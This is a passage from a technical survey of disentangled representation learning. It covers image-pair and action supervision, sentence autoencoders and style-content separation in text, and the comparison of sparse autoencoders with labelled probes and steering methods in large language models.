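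With 100 labelled images, the score for the linked pair fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Each repaired coordinate also has a name, because it estimates a labelled factor. Linear regression failed when the mixing had spread to other units or when a factor had no natural order, such as a category. In those cases, a small neural network could do better. Someone also has to suspect which factors are linked before labelling them.

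Training on pairs of images can separate correlated factors without labels. Träuble and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE on pairs that differed in one factor but still followed the correlation, so a large object never appeared at an angle that the correlated data excluded. Changes in a linked factor were therefore usually small. The models still separated the factors much better than unsupervised models did, and many reached a perfect DCI score. Size and angle rise together across the dataset, but within a pair one changes while the other stays the same, which is information that single images do not contain.

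If a code mixes a sensitive attribute with a relevant one, a classifier that uses the relevant attribute to make decisions about people will also use the sensitive one. Training on image pairs greatly reduced this unfairness in the experiments. But this training requires pairs in which one attribute changes while the other stays fixed, and nobody can photograph the same person with a different ethnicity.

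### Actions as supervision

An agent that can act on its surroundings can produce its own pairs. If a robot takes a picture, turns one joint and takes another, the two pictures differ in that joint's angle and share most other factors. In the theory behind Ada-GVAE, every pair results from an *intervention*, a deliberate change to some of the factors, but the method works without a record of which ones. With a robot, the command identifies the factor that was changed, so the pair is one of Shu and colleagues' change pairs, and the unit that responds can be named after the command.

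Actions rarely change just one thing. Turning a joint may also move a shadow or push an object across the table. By the rule about overlaps, if one set of pairs changes the joint and the lighting, and another changes the joint and the object's position, training on both guarantees that a unit is restricted to the joint, as long as the model fits both sets. Shu and colleagues tried six such combinations on 3D Shapes. Five worked as predicted, and they traced the sixth's failure to a GAN that failed to match the data.

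Träuble and colleagues trained another 1,020 models on pairs drawn from distributions meant to represent interventions. The factors were still correlated, and the improvement was the same as before. This is encouraging for using pairs produced by actions, though a program again supplied the pairs. For videos without recorded commands, another option is to learn codes for the actions from the images, as *GDLAM* (2026) does for robots.

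Locatello and colleagues pointed out in the few-labels study that training through interaction is often slow, because a real robot arm takes time to move, and that processing video takes more computation than processing single images. By comparison, a hundred labels take little effort to collect. Actions also reveal only the factors that the agent can change. A robot arm can learn about its joints and the objects within reach, but not about the age of a person nearby.

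### The options compared

The table lists the main choices in order, from the least specific information to the most. For all of them, the names still need testing on new images, because a guarantee about axes holds only as far as its assumptions do, and a label specifies what a unit should mean but does not ensure that the unit learned it.

| Information collected | Are the axes fixed? | Are the names fixed? | Labour left after training | Factors that can be missed |
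|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images only | No; it depends on how well the model suits the data | No | Choose a run and name every unit | Those that barely affect the reconstruction |
| Pairs sharing unknown factors (Locatello and colleagues, Ada-GVAE) | Yes, under the theorem's conditions | No | Name every unit, by hand or with about 100 labels | Those that never change separately within a pair |
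| Pairs sharing a named factor (Shu and colleagues) | Consistency only, unless the pairs cover every factor | Yes, but not the direction | Find each unit's direction | Those not on the list |
| Rankings on a named factor (Shu and colleagues) | Consistency only, unless the rankings cover every factor | Yes, with the direction | Little besides testing | Those not on the list or without an order |
| 100 to 1,000 labelled images (Locatello and colleagues, few labels) | Often, if the labels cover every factor | Yes, if used in training | Little besides testing | Those not on the list |
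| Phrases matched by CLIP (Gabbay and colleagues) | Often, for the listed attributes | Yes, as CLIP interprets them | Check CLIP's labels and examine the residual code | Those that are hard to put into words |
| One label per demonstration (Hristov and Ramamoorthy) | Largely, for the units tied to labels | Yes, for those units | Examine the remaining units | Those outside the label groups |
| Pairs produced by known actions | Restrictiveness only, unless the actions cover every factor | Yes, from the commands | Check for side effects of each action | Those that no available action changes |

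## Sentence autoencoders with and without labels

Sentences also have factors of variation, such as tense, negation and whether a review is favourable. Methods that separate size from angle in pictures should in principle separate these too, but text is harder, partly because words are discrete. A verb cannot move gradually from "forgot" to "forgets" the way a pixel can get slightly lighter, so one small change in a latent unit may alter nothing and the next may alter several words.

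The decoder is different too. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built a VAE from two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The encoder turns the sentence into a code $z$, and the decoder predicts each word from the code and all the words before it:

$$\log p(x|z) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A text decoder can predict much of a sentence from the words it has already seen, whereas an image decoder that scores each pixel separately depends on the code to coordinate the pixels. In nearly all the early runs by Bowman and colleagues, the KL penalty fell to zero, which is called posterior collapse, and the decoder became an ordinary language model.

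### Why collapse can be the best solution

A dataset with known statistics shows that collapse can be what the objective rewards, rather than a training failure. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, generated 720,000 sentences of the form "in [year], [name] was a [occupation] in [city]" by combining 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations and 30 cities with three word orders. A perfect language model would give each sentence the same probability, for a loss of $\ln 720{,}000 \approx 13.49$ nats per sentence. The sum of a VAE's reconstruction error and KL penalty cannot average less than this. The table gives averages over five runs of models with four latent units.

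| Model | KL penalty (nats) | Reconstruction error (nats) | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.02 | 13.48 | 0.4 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.2 | 4.25 | 9.72 | 1.0 |
| VAE with a capacity target of 10 nats | 10.00 | 9.48 | 3.4 |
| VAE with a sparse prior, β = 0.01 | 15.38 | 7.12 | 3.2 |

The plain VAE had already reached the optimum without using its code, so better training could not have helped. When a decoder can model the dependence between words by itself, each nat of information in the code reduces the reconstruction loss by at most one nat. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to set β below 1 before using the code could reduce the total loss.

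With β lowered to 0.2, only one unit was active, so the four factors could not each have their own unit. The capacity target spread the code over more units, but its 10 nats reduced the reconstruction error by only 4 nats, so the decoder still did not use much of the information in the code.

### Making the decoder use the code

Bowman and colleagues had proposed two remedies. The first, *KL annealing*, gradually raises the weight on the KL penalty from 0 to 1 during training. The code gains information while the weight is low, loses most of it as the penalty takes effect, then slowly regains some. The second, *word dropout*, replaces some of the preceding words with a placeholder during training, so that the decoder has to get the missing information from the code.

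On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the code held 2 nats per sentence with a normal decoder, and the total loss was 101 nats, compared with 100 for a language model without a code. With all the preceding words hidden from the decoder, the code held 15 nats and the loss was 125 nats, compared with 135 without a code. The code became much more useful only because the decoder had become much worse at predicting text.

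A VAE's code space is smoother than an ordinary autoencoder's, so points between the codes of two sentences decode to better sentences. Bowman and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder produced strings such as "horses are to buy any groceries" from points halfway between two codes. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) explains that a VAE's KL penalty packs all the codes into one region, and the reconstruction term trains the decoder to write well-formed sentences from codes in that region. Without this smoothness, traversals would mostly produce nonsense.

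Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of giving the code to the decoder. One used it only to set the decoder's starting state, and the other supplied it again at every word. At the same KL penalty, the second method raised the average number of active units from 1.2 to 2.0 on the sentences about occupations and generally improved the separation scores.

### Separation without labels

Zhang and colleagues scored their models on six separation measures, using the occupation sentences and a second synthetic dataset whose factors were parts of speech. Different models had similar average scores, but scores for the same model varied widely with the random seed. Locatello and colleagues had found much the same for images. The VAE with the sparse prior did best on the occupation sentences but worse than an ordinary autoencoder on the second dataset, where a factor such as the adverb may be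 absent from a sentence.

They then trained VAEs on four-part strings such as "A9 B17 C13 D3", in which each letter is a factor with 20 values. They picked the model with the highest fixed-factor score and changed its units, one at a time, from their values for one string to their values for another. Only the first unit affected the output, and it changed only the value of A. In the model with the highest mutual information gap, the first unit changed both A and B, and the other three had no effect. The models that scored highest on these two metrics therefore had codes that a user could hardly control.

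Mercatali and Freitas (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, argued that the units should be discrete because most properties of a sentence are. Their model, DCTC, gives each unit a fixed number of categories, such as three for tense. During training, it replaces the choice of category with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through.

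They tested it on dSentences, a synthetic dataset of 37,000 sentences with nine labelled factors, and on 600,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, from which a parser extracted five factors. For the traversals, they counted a factor as separated if its unit changed only that factor.

| Model | Factors separated, dSentences (of 9) | MIG, dSentences | MIG, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 4 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
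| β-TCVAE | 6 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| FactorVAE | 7 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| VQ-VAE (discrete, no independence penalty) | 2 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| DCTC | 8 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

DCTC did best on both measures. Among the continuous models, FactorVAE separated the most factors in the traversals but had the lowest MIG. No model separated verb style (gerund or infinitive).

DCTC trained without labels, but Mercatali and Freitas specified the number of factors and how many values each had. InfoGAN's assumption of ten equally common digits relied on similar knowledge, which ordinary text does not provide. It is also unclear why DCTC succeeded. Its objective pushes the total correlation towards a target that rises from 0 to 30 nats, but nine discrete units of these sizes can reach at most about 6.4. As published, the penalty would therefore reward dependence between units late in training. The discrete units and their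 known sizes may explain more of the result than the penalty does.

### A sentence in a traversal

Suppose a model has a unit that someone wants to call "tense". This invented traversal starts from "The waiter forgot our order yesterday."

| Unit value | Output |
|---|---|
| −2 | The waiter forgot our order yesterday. |
| −1 | The waiter forgot our order yesterday. |
| 0 | The waiter forgets our order every day. |
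| 1 | The waiter will forget our order tomorrow. |
| 2 | The waiter will bring our order tomorrow. |

The verb goes from past to present to future, so the name seems to fit. The time phrase also changes, because "will forget our order yesterday" is ungrammatical. Someone must decide whether the time phrase belongs to tense or is a separate factor that the unit should not change. In the last row, the verb itself is different and the sentence is no longer a complaint, but a program that checked only tense would still pass every row.

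Real models make the same kind of error. When Mercatali and Freitas changed the unit that should have controlled tense in a β-VAE, "you will not attend the party" became "you will not sign the paper", which is still in the future tense.

Rotation is easier to verify than tense. The program that drew a shape also recorded its angle, the angle can vary continuously, and the shape can turn without changing size. The form of a verb sometimes doesn't show its tense. "They put the soup on the table" could describe a habit or a past event. In "The flight leaves tomorrow", a present-tense verb describes a future event, so a parser and a reader may give different labels.

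Sentiment is harder still because it can depend on the subject. "The soup was cold" is a complaint about onion soup but not about gazpacho. Changing "rude" to "friendly" also changes what the sentence reports, whereas rotating a heart doesn't change its shape. Vishnubhotla, Hirst and Rudzicz (2021), in *An Evaluation of Disentangled Representation Learning for Texts*, report that some researchers treat any property a model can manipulate as style, including sentiment, while others insist that a change of style must preserve meaning.

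### Training with sentiment labels, loss by loss

Most of the labelled methods split the code into two blocks, one for style and one for everything else, which they call content, instead of giving each factor its own unit. In *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2018) used a style code $s$ of 8 numbers and a content code $c$ of 128. They trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative, without any pairs of sentences that said the same thing in two styles.

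Take the invented review "the soup was delicious", labelled positive. It contributes to five losses:

1. **Reconstruction.** The decoder must predict each word from $s$, $c$ and the preceding words.
2. **Sentiment in the style code.** A classifier reads $s$ and predicts the label. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$.
3. **No sentiment in the content code.** A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the label from $c$. The encoder then tries to make the adversary's prediction as uncertain as possible. A prediction of 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and an even split has the maximum, 0.69.
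4. **Subject matter in the content code.** Another classifier reads $c$ and predicts which words the sentence contains, leaving out function words and a published list of sentiment words. Here only "soup" remains.
5. **No subject matter in the style code.** An adversary tries to predict "soup" from $s$, and the encoder again raises its uncertainty.

With the weights that John and colleagues chose, the total to minimise is

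$$J = J_{\text{rec}} + 10\,J_{\text{label from } s} - H_{\text{label from } c} + 3\,J_{\text{words from } c} - 0.03\,H_{\text{words from } s},$$

where each $H$ is the entropy of an adversary's prediction. The VAE version adds KL penalties with a weight of only 0.03, again far below 1. For each batch, training first updates the two adversaries and then everything else.

To make a review negative, the program keeps $c$ and replaces $s$ with the average style code of the negative training sentences. On Yelp, a separate classifier assigned 93.4% of the rewritten sentences to the intended sentiment, compared with 10.6% for a VAE without the four extra losses. With only the two sentiment losses, the figure was 91.2%, but the rewritten sentences shared only 17% of their words with the originals. Adding the two content losses raised this overlap to 47%.

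Even so, "the restaurant itself is romantic and quiet" became "the restaurant itself was dirty". The sentiment changed as intended and the sentence is still about the restaurant, but it no longer describes the atmosphere, and the tense changed from present to past.

The labels determine what the style code means as a whole before training starts, but not what any of its eight numbers means. The content code holds everything the labels don't cover, like the residual code in Gabbay and colleagues' image model.

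### Estimating the overlap between style and content

Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replaced the adversaries with a penalty on mutual information. If $x$ is the sentence and $y$ its style label, they minimise

$$I(s;c) - I(c;x) - I(s;y).$$

The first term keeps the two codes independent, the second keeps the sentence's information in $c$, and the third keeps the label's information in $s$. Without $y$, the underlying measure would be symmetric in $s$ and $c$, so either could be the style.

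Minimising $I(s;c)$ requires an upper bound instead of InfoGAN's lower one, so Cheng and colleagues train a network to predict the style code from the content code. For each sentence $j$, they compare its prediction from the sentence's own content with its prediction from the content of a randomly chosen sentence $k$:

$$\hat R_j = \log p(s_j|c_j) - \log p(s_j|c_k).$$

If content contains no information about style, the two terms are equal on average and the estimate is zero. The proof that the estimate is an upper bound uses the true distribution $p(s|c)$, so the bound is not strictly guaranteed when a trained network replaces that distribution.

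The penalty reduced leakage. On Yelp, one measure of the distance between the content codes of positive and negative reviews was 0.063, compared with 0.217 without the penalty and 0.181 for the model of John and colleagues. But rewriting was barely more successful than with the older model, with 85.7% of sentences reaching the intended sentiment against 85.0%, so reducing leakage does not necessarily make a model better at editing sentences.

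### How much style remains in the content code

The decoder may follow $s$ and ignore traces of sentiment in $c$, so a successful rewrite does not show that the codes are separate. Training a new classifier on the content code tests this directly. On Yelp, John and colleagues predicted sentiment from the VAE's content code with 69.7% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for always guessing the more common label. On Amazon, the figures were 69.3% and 51.2%. The 18-point difference on Amazon means that a substantial amount of sentiment information remains in the content code, although they described the results as slightly better than guessing.

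Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested leakage more thoroughly on PersonageNLG, a synthetic collection of 88,000 restaurant descriptions. Each description expresses a known list of facts in the style of one of five personalities, so both style and content have exact labels. Their VAEs often left one of the two codes completely unused, so they used a denoising autoencoder, which rebuilds a sentence from a slightly damaged copy. Lower numbers mean less leakage in every column.

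| Supervision | Style read from content code (F1) | Content read from style code (F1) | Style words shared by nearest neighbours in content code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Style labels | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Style and content labels | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase pairs | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase pairs and style labels | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The labels worked almost perfectly by the measure in the first column, where guessing among five equally common styles would score about 0.2. The last column is much less encouraging. It shows how much of the wording unrelated to the facts a sentence shares with the sentence whose content code is most similar. Even with labels for both style and content, this overlap was 0.85, higher than the 0.70 for nearest neighbours in the *style* code. Apparently, a simple classifier could barely identify the style category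 from the content code, but the code still kept much of the style's wording.

In every version, the style code also still contained information about content. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined one sentence's content with another's style, the best model's output matched 39% of the intended content and 72% of the intended style words. They concluded that useful separation needs heavy supervision of both style and content, which requires labels that real text rarely has.

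### Labels for the parts of a definition

Labels based on grammar and meaning can be more detailed than "positive" or "negative". In *Learning Disentangled Representations for Natural Language Definitions*, Carvalho, Mercatali and colleagues (2022) used labels for the role each phrase plays in a dictionary definition. In "english poets who lived in the lake district", for instance, "poets" is the general category, "english" a distinguishing quality and "in the lake district" a location. A program assigned these labels automatically to roughly two million definitions from WordNet, Wiktionary and Wikipedia.

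The study compared three versions of a VAE: one without labels, one that also reconstructed the roles, and one whose decoder received the roles as an extra input. With a transformer-based VAE, the third version raised the fixed-factor score from 0.516 to 0.589 on Wiktionary and from 0.513 to 0.641 on Wikipedia. But its mutual information gap never exceeded 0.043, and on WordNet the gap fell from 0.023 to 0.006. The highest gap in the study, 0.112, came from an unlabelled model.

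The traversals looked better than expected from these scores. One kept the idea of flying while "a flying creature" became an animal and then an insect. But another went from "a martial art developed in Israel" to an ancient Buddhist dagger, which is hard to describe as a change in one property. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements they saw in the traversals did not clearly correlate with the scores.

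### What replaced these models

*Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021) offered an alternative to training a separate autoencoder. It started from BERT, a pretrained language model, and learned which weights or hidden units to switch off so that the rest represented one property and not another. This separated sentiment from film genre, and toxicity from dialect, at least as well as earlier VAE and adversarial methods, and often better. The method still required the properties to be specified in advance.

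Work on rewriting text also moved away from separate codes, and *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes methods that change style without first separating it from content. Sentence VAEs remain a research topic, and *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) cites LangVAE, a tool for building them from language models. But for everyday rewriting, a user can now ask a general language model to put a paragraph in the past tense or make it friendlier. Because the instruction names the property in ordinary words, the user needs no latent unit for it, but the rewritten paragraph doesn't show where the model represents tense or tone internally.

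## Sparse autoencoders and labelled probes in large language models

A large language model represents each token as a vector and updates that vector at every layer. The vector may hold information about tense, tone and thousands of other properties, but a single coordinate usually mixes several of them. Researchers now separate these properties without labels mainly by training sparse autoencoders on the vectors, rather than on images or sentences.

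### An autoencoder with few active units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues set out the encoder and decoder in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). For a vector $x$ from the language model, they are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, so a unit is either inactive or positive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Researchers call the set of these directions a *dictionary*. In the basic version, training minimises

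$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active units. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could halve a unit's penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the unit's values and doubling its direction. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values for each token.

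β-VAE limits the total information in a short code, and its prior treats the units as independent. A sparse autoencoder has no prior and adds no noise, and it usually has more units than the vector has coordinates. It relies instead on the assumption that only a few of the properties a model can represent apply to any one token. The units need not be independent, so one for French text and one for the word "le" can often be active together. Rare properties are also cheap to record. A unit that is active on one token in 10,000 costs nothing on the other 9,999.

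An L1 sparsity penalty favours particular axes, as noise with diagonal covariance does in a VAE. Rotating the code (2, 0) by 45° gives (1.41, 1.41), which raises the penalty from $2\lambda$ to $2.83\lambda$.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model's vectors have only two coordinates, but the model represents three properties of a text: whether it is French, computer code or a recipe. It gives them directions 120° apart:

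$$a_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad a_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad a_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

If each text has exactly one of the three properties, and these are equally common and equally strong, the vectors vary by the same amount in every direction. Principal component analysis then cannot single out any axis, and it could return only two axes anyway.

A sparse autoencoder with three units can use these directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with no bias terms. A piece of computer code with strength 2 has the vector $2a_2 = (-1,\,1.73)$. Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves the activations (0, 2, 0), from which the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly. Training with the sparsity penalty would shrink the 2 to $2-\lambda/2$. TopK avoids this shrinkage.

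The method works less well when properties occur together. A French text that contains computer code, with both properties at strength 1, has the vector (0.5, 0.87). The encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both properties come out at half their strength. If all three properties are present at strength 1, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and no method could tell this text from one with none of them.

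### How many units reappear with another seed

Researchers don't know the directions in a real language model as we did the three in this example, so they check whether separate training runs find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the units one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less) in both the encoder and the decoder.

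Two sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 units, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their units. With 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on Pythia and found that about 35% of a run's units appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these units had clear and accurate descriptions, so a single run can miss properties that a person could name. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more units.

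Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable design choices. This is the average similarity of matched units, so it does not contradict the lower figures, which give the share of units that match well.

Even similar dictionaries can produce different codes. If values may be negative and two units may be active in the two-dimensional example, the vector $2a_2$ can also be written as $-2a_1-2a_3$, so two encoders with the same dictionary could describe one text in different ways. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved more generally that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well with different active units. This ambiguity resembles the one in the impossibility theorem for disentangled codes, but it remains even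 after the dictionary is fixed.

Nelson and colleagues also proved a positive result. Two runs learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, under three main conditions:

1. Both runs reconstruct the data accurately.
2. The directions active on any two inputs are nearly perpendicular.
3. The units occur in varied combinations, with varied strengths.

Nelson and colleagues then changed the autoencoder to meet these conditions more closely. On synthetic data with random directions, the share of active units common to two runs rose from 11% with TopK to 99.7% with one modified version. On Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, but the runs shared only 40% of their active units. Allowing negative values raised this share to 63%. The version that reached 99.7% on synthetic data reconstructed Pythia's vectors best, but its runs shared only 38% of their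 active units, which they attribute to the difficulty of training this version.

Sparse coding can recover individual factors from neurons that mix them, but *Complete or Sparse* (2026) adds that recovery generally fails if the network has too few neurons for the number of factors.

### The units that change between runs

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on GPT-2. About 52% of the units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Their test was more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions and did not require one-to-one matches.

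The basic version with a penalty on activity was much more repeatable. With a similar number of active units, 81% of its units were stable and 0.3% unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's vectors, compared with 89% for TopK. A user who wants names that still apply after retraining may accept the lower explained variance.

Removing the unstable units damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable units. The unstable units were also less interesting to name, since automatic descriptions mentioned a fragment of a word for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable units.

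Some of this instability was the rotation problem again, confined to part of the dictionary. Unstable units from different runs covered much the same region of GPT-2's vector space but divided it along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

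Agreement between seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which description scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random values, few units were stable across seeds.

### Do larger dictionaries split features?

The number of units also affects what each one represents. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. The new units responded to letters, digits and encoded text, respectively.

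A larger dictionary may also combine properties into single units. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six units can have one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine units can have one for each combination. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, describing the square with two units gives a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" unit pointing halfway between them needs a value of $\sqrt 2$, which gives a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty is therefore lower for the combined unit, although most people would call colour and shape the basic factors.

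Leask and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries do this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder broke a unit for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers also moved units from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these units improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others mostly repeated what it already had. The researchers concluded that neither a small nor a large dictionary gives a complete list of basic units, and advised choosing the size to suit the task.

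Some splits have no apparent meaning. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) found a binary property split across ten or more units. Each unit was active on a different small set of examples, and the sets had no clear interpretation.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting is often temporary. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-unit dictionaries had a match in every larger one. This is reassuring for common features, but those matches make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so they provide little evidence about the rest.

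They also followed a unit for text beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 512 units, it was active on 88–99% of the examples beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". In one of 2,048 units, the closest match was active on only 24–39% of them, because other units responded to those beginnings instead. Still larger dictionaries again had a general "a" unit, alongside the specific ones. The drop disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could have as many active units as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on the number of active units caused the split.

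Their theory includes a uniqueness theorem. It assumes that every vector is an exact combination of at most $K$ features with suitably distinct directions, and that every set of $K$ features occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size can describe all the vectors with $K$ active units each, and a smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ for some vectors. The coloured shapes do not meet these assumptions, because no object is both blue and red, and the strengths of "blue" and "square" never vary separately. If they did, one fixed "blue square" direction could not reproduce every blue square. The disagreement with Leask and colleagues therefore depends partly on whether properties of text vary this freely.

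### Naming a whole dictionary

As in β-VAE, training produces units without names. A person spending one minute on each would need about 2,200 hours to name 131,072 units, and some dictionaries have a million or more, so language models write most of the descriptions. If a dictionary trained from another seed shares only 30% of the units, most of these descriptions cannot apply to it.

Larger dictionaries can make units easier to name by separating unrelated meanings. Peng and colleagues found a unit in a 4,096-unit dictionary that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate units for these meanings.

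### Probes trained with labels

If the property is already known, a researcher can label some texts and train a probe instead. The usual probe is logistic regression on the language model's vector:

$$P(\text{property present}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}} .$$

Training finds the direction $w$ that best separates the labelled examples, and the label supplies the name.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a tweet is happy. The main experiments used the 2024 model Gemma 2 9B. For the sparse autoencoder, they picked the 16 or 128 units whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on those units. Both approaches therefore used labels, and the comparison tested whether the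 sparse autoencoder's units gave the classifier better inputs than the original vector did.

The classifiers built on sparse autoencoders beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of the datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the sparse autoencoder classifiers to do better in difficult conditions, so they also tried small training sets, unbalanced classes and incorrect labels. Adding these classifiers to the available methods did not improve the average result in any of these conditions.

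It also did not help when the test texts differed from the training texts. A unit for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The sparse autoencoder beat the baseline, an ordinary probe, on 19.6% of datasets when it could use every token and the ordinary probe could use only the last one. When the ordinary probe could also use every token, that figure fell to 8.7%.

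Work from 2026 has not reversed the result. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced autoencoders that beat earlier designs on another benchmark but improved only marginally on these 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features are known. Labelled probes reached an average F1 score of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. A mismatch between human labels and the real features cannot explain this gap, because the labels came from the true features. However, the probes had labels for a very large sample, which is rarely available in practice.

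Probes can also work with few examples of the property itself. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of equal numbers of each, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. Negative examples are often plentiful, so this takes little extra effort. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and a subtler one may need more examples.

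### Steering with labelled examples

A direction can also change what a model writes. The simplest labelled method subtracts the average vector of texts without a concept from that of texts with it:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}, \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha w .$$

Here $h$ is the model's vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. With a sparse autoencoder, a unit's decoder direction replaces $w$.

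*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders and labelled methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The labelled methods used 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. A language model wrote most of the examples. For steering, another language model judged whether the output contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three is poor.

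| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

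Using labels to choose the unit closed about 90% of the detection gap between the sparse autoencoder and the best method. The dictionaries usually contained a suitable unit, but its automatic description often failed to identify it. Better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the sparse autoencoder, so learning a direction from labels does not guarantee that it controls the output.

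According to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders in response to these two benchmarks.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted AxBench by replacing the automatic descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had added to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each forum, they looked for units whose activity predicted a tag, removed those with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of unit and tag. They also tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several forums, the units steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but not as well as prompting.

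This shows that some units are good controls when they have the right names, but not that a dictionary has such a unit for every concept a user wants, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches, while AxBench started from a fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs at least 50 labelled posts per tag, so it loses part of the advantage of training without labels.

### Concepts that nobody thought to label

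Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that both benchmarks start from a concept that someone has already named. A probe for happiness cannot reveal that clicks on a headline depend on something else. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can first look for units that predict clicks and then read the descriptions of those units. Researchers have used this approach on news headlines, and on speeches in Congress to find which concepts predict a speaker's party. One dictionary trained on the speeches had a unit for criticism of inaction by Congress, a concept few people would think to label in advance.

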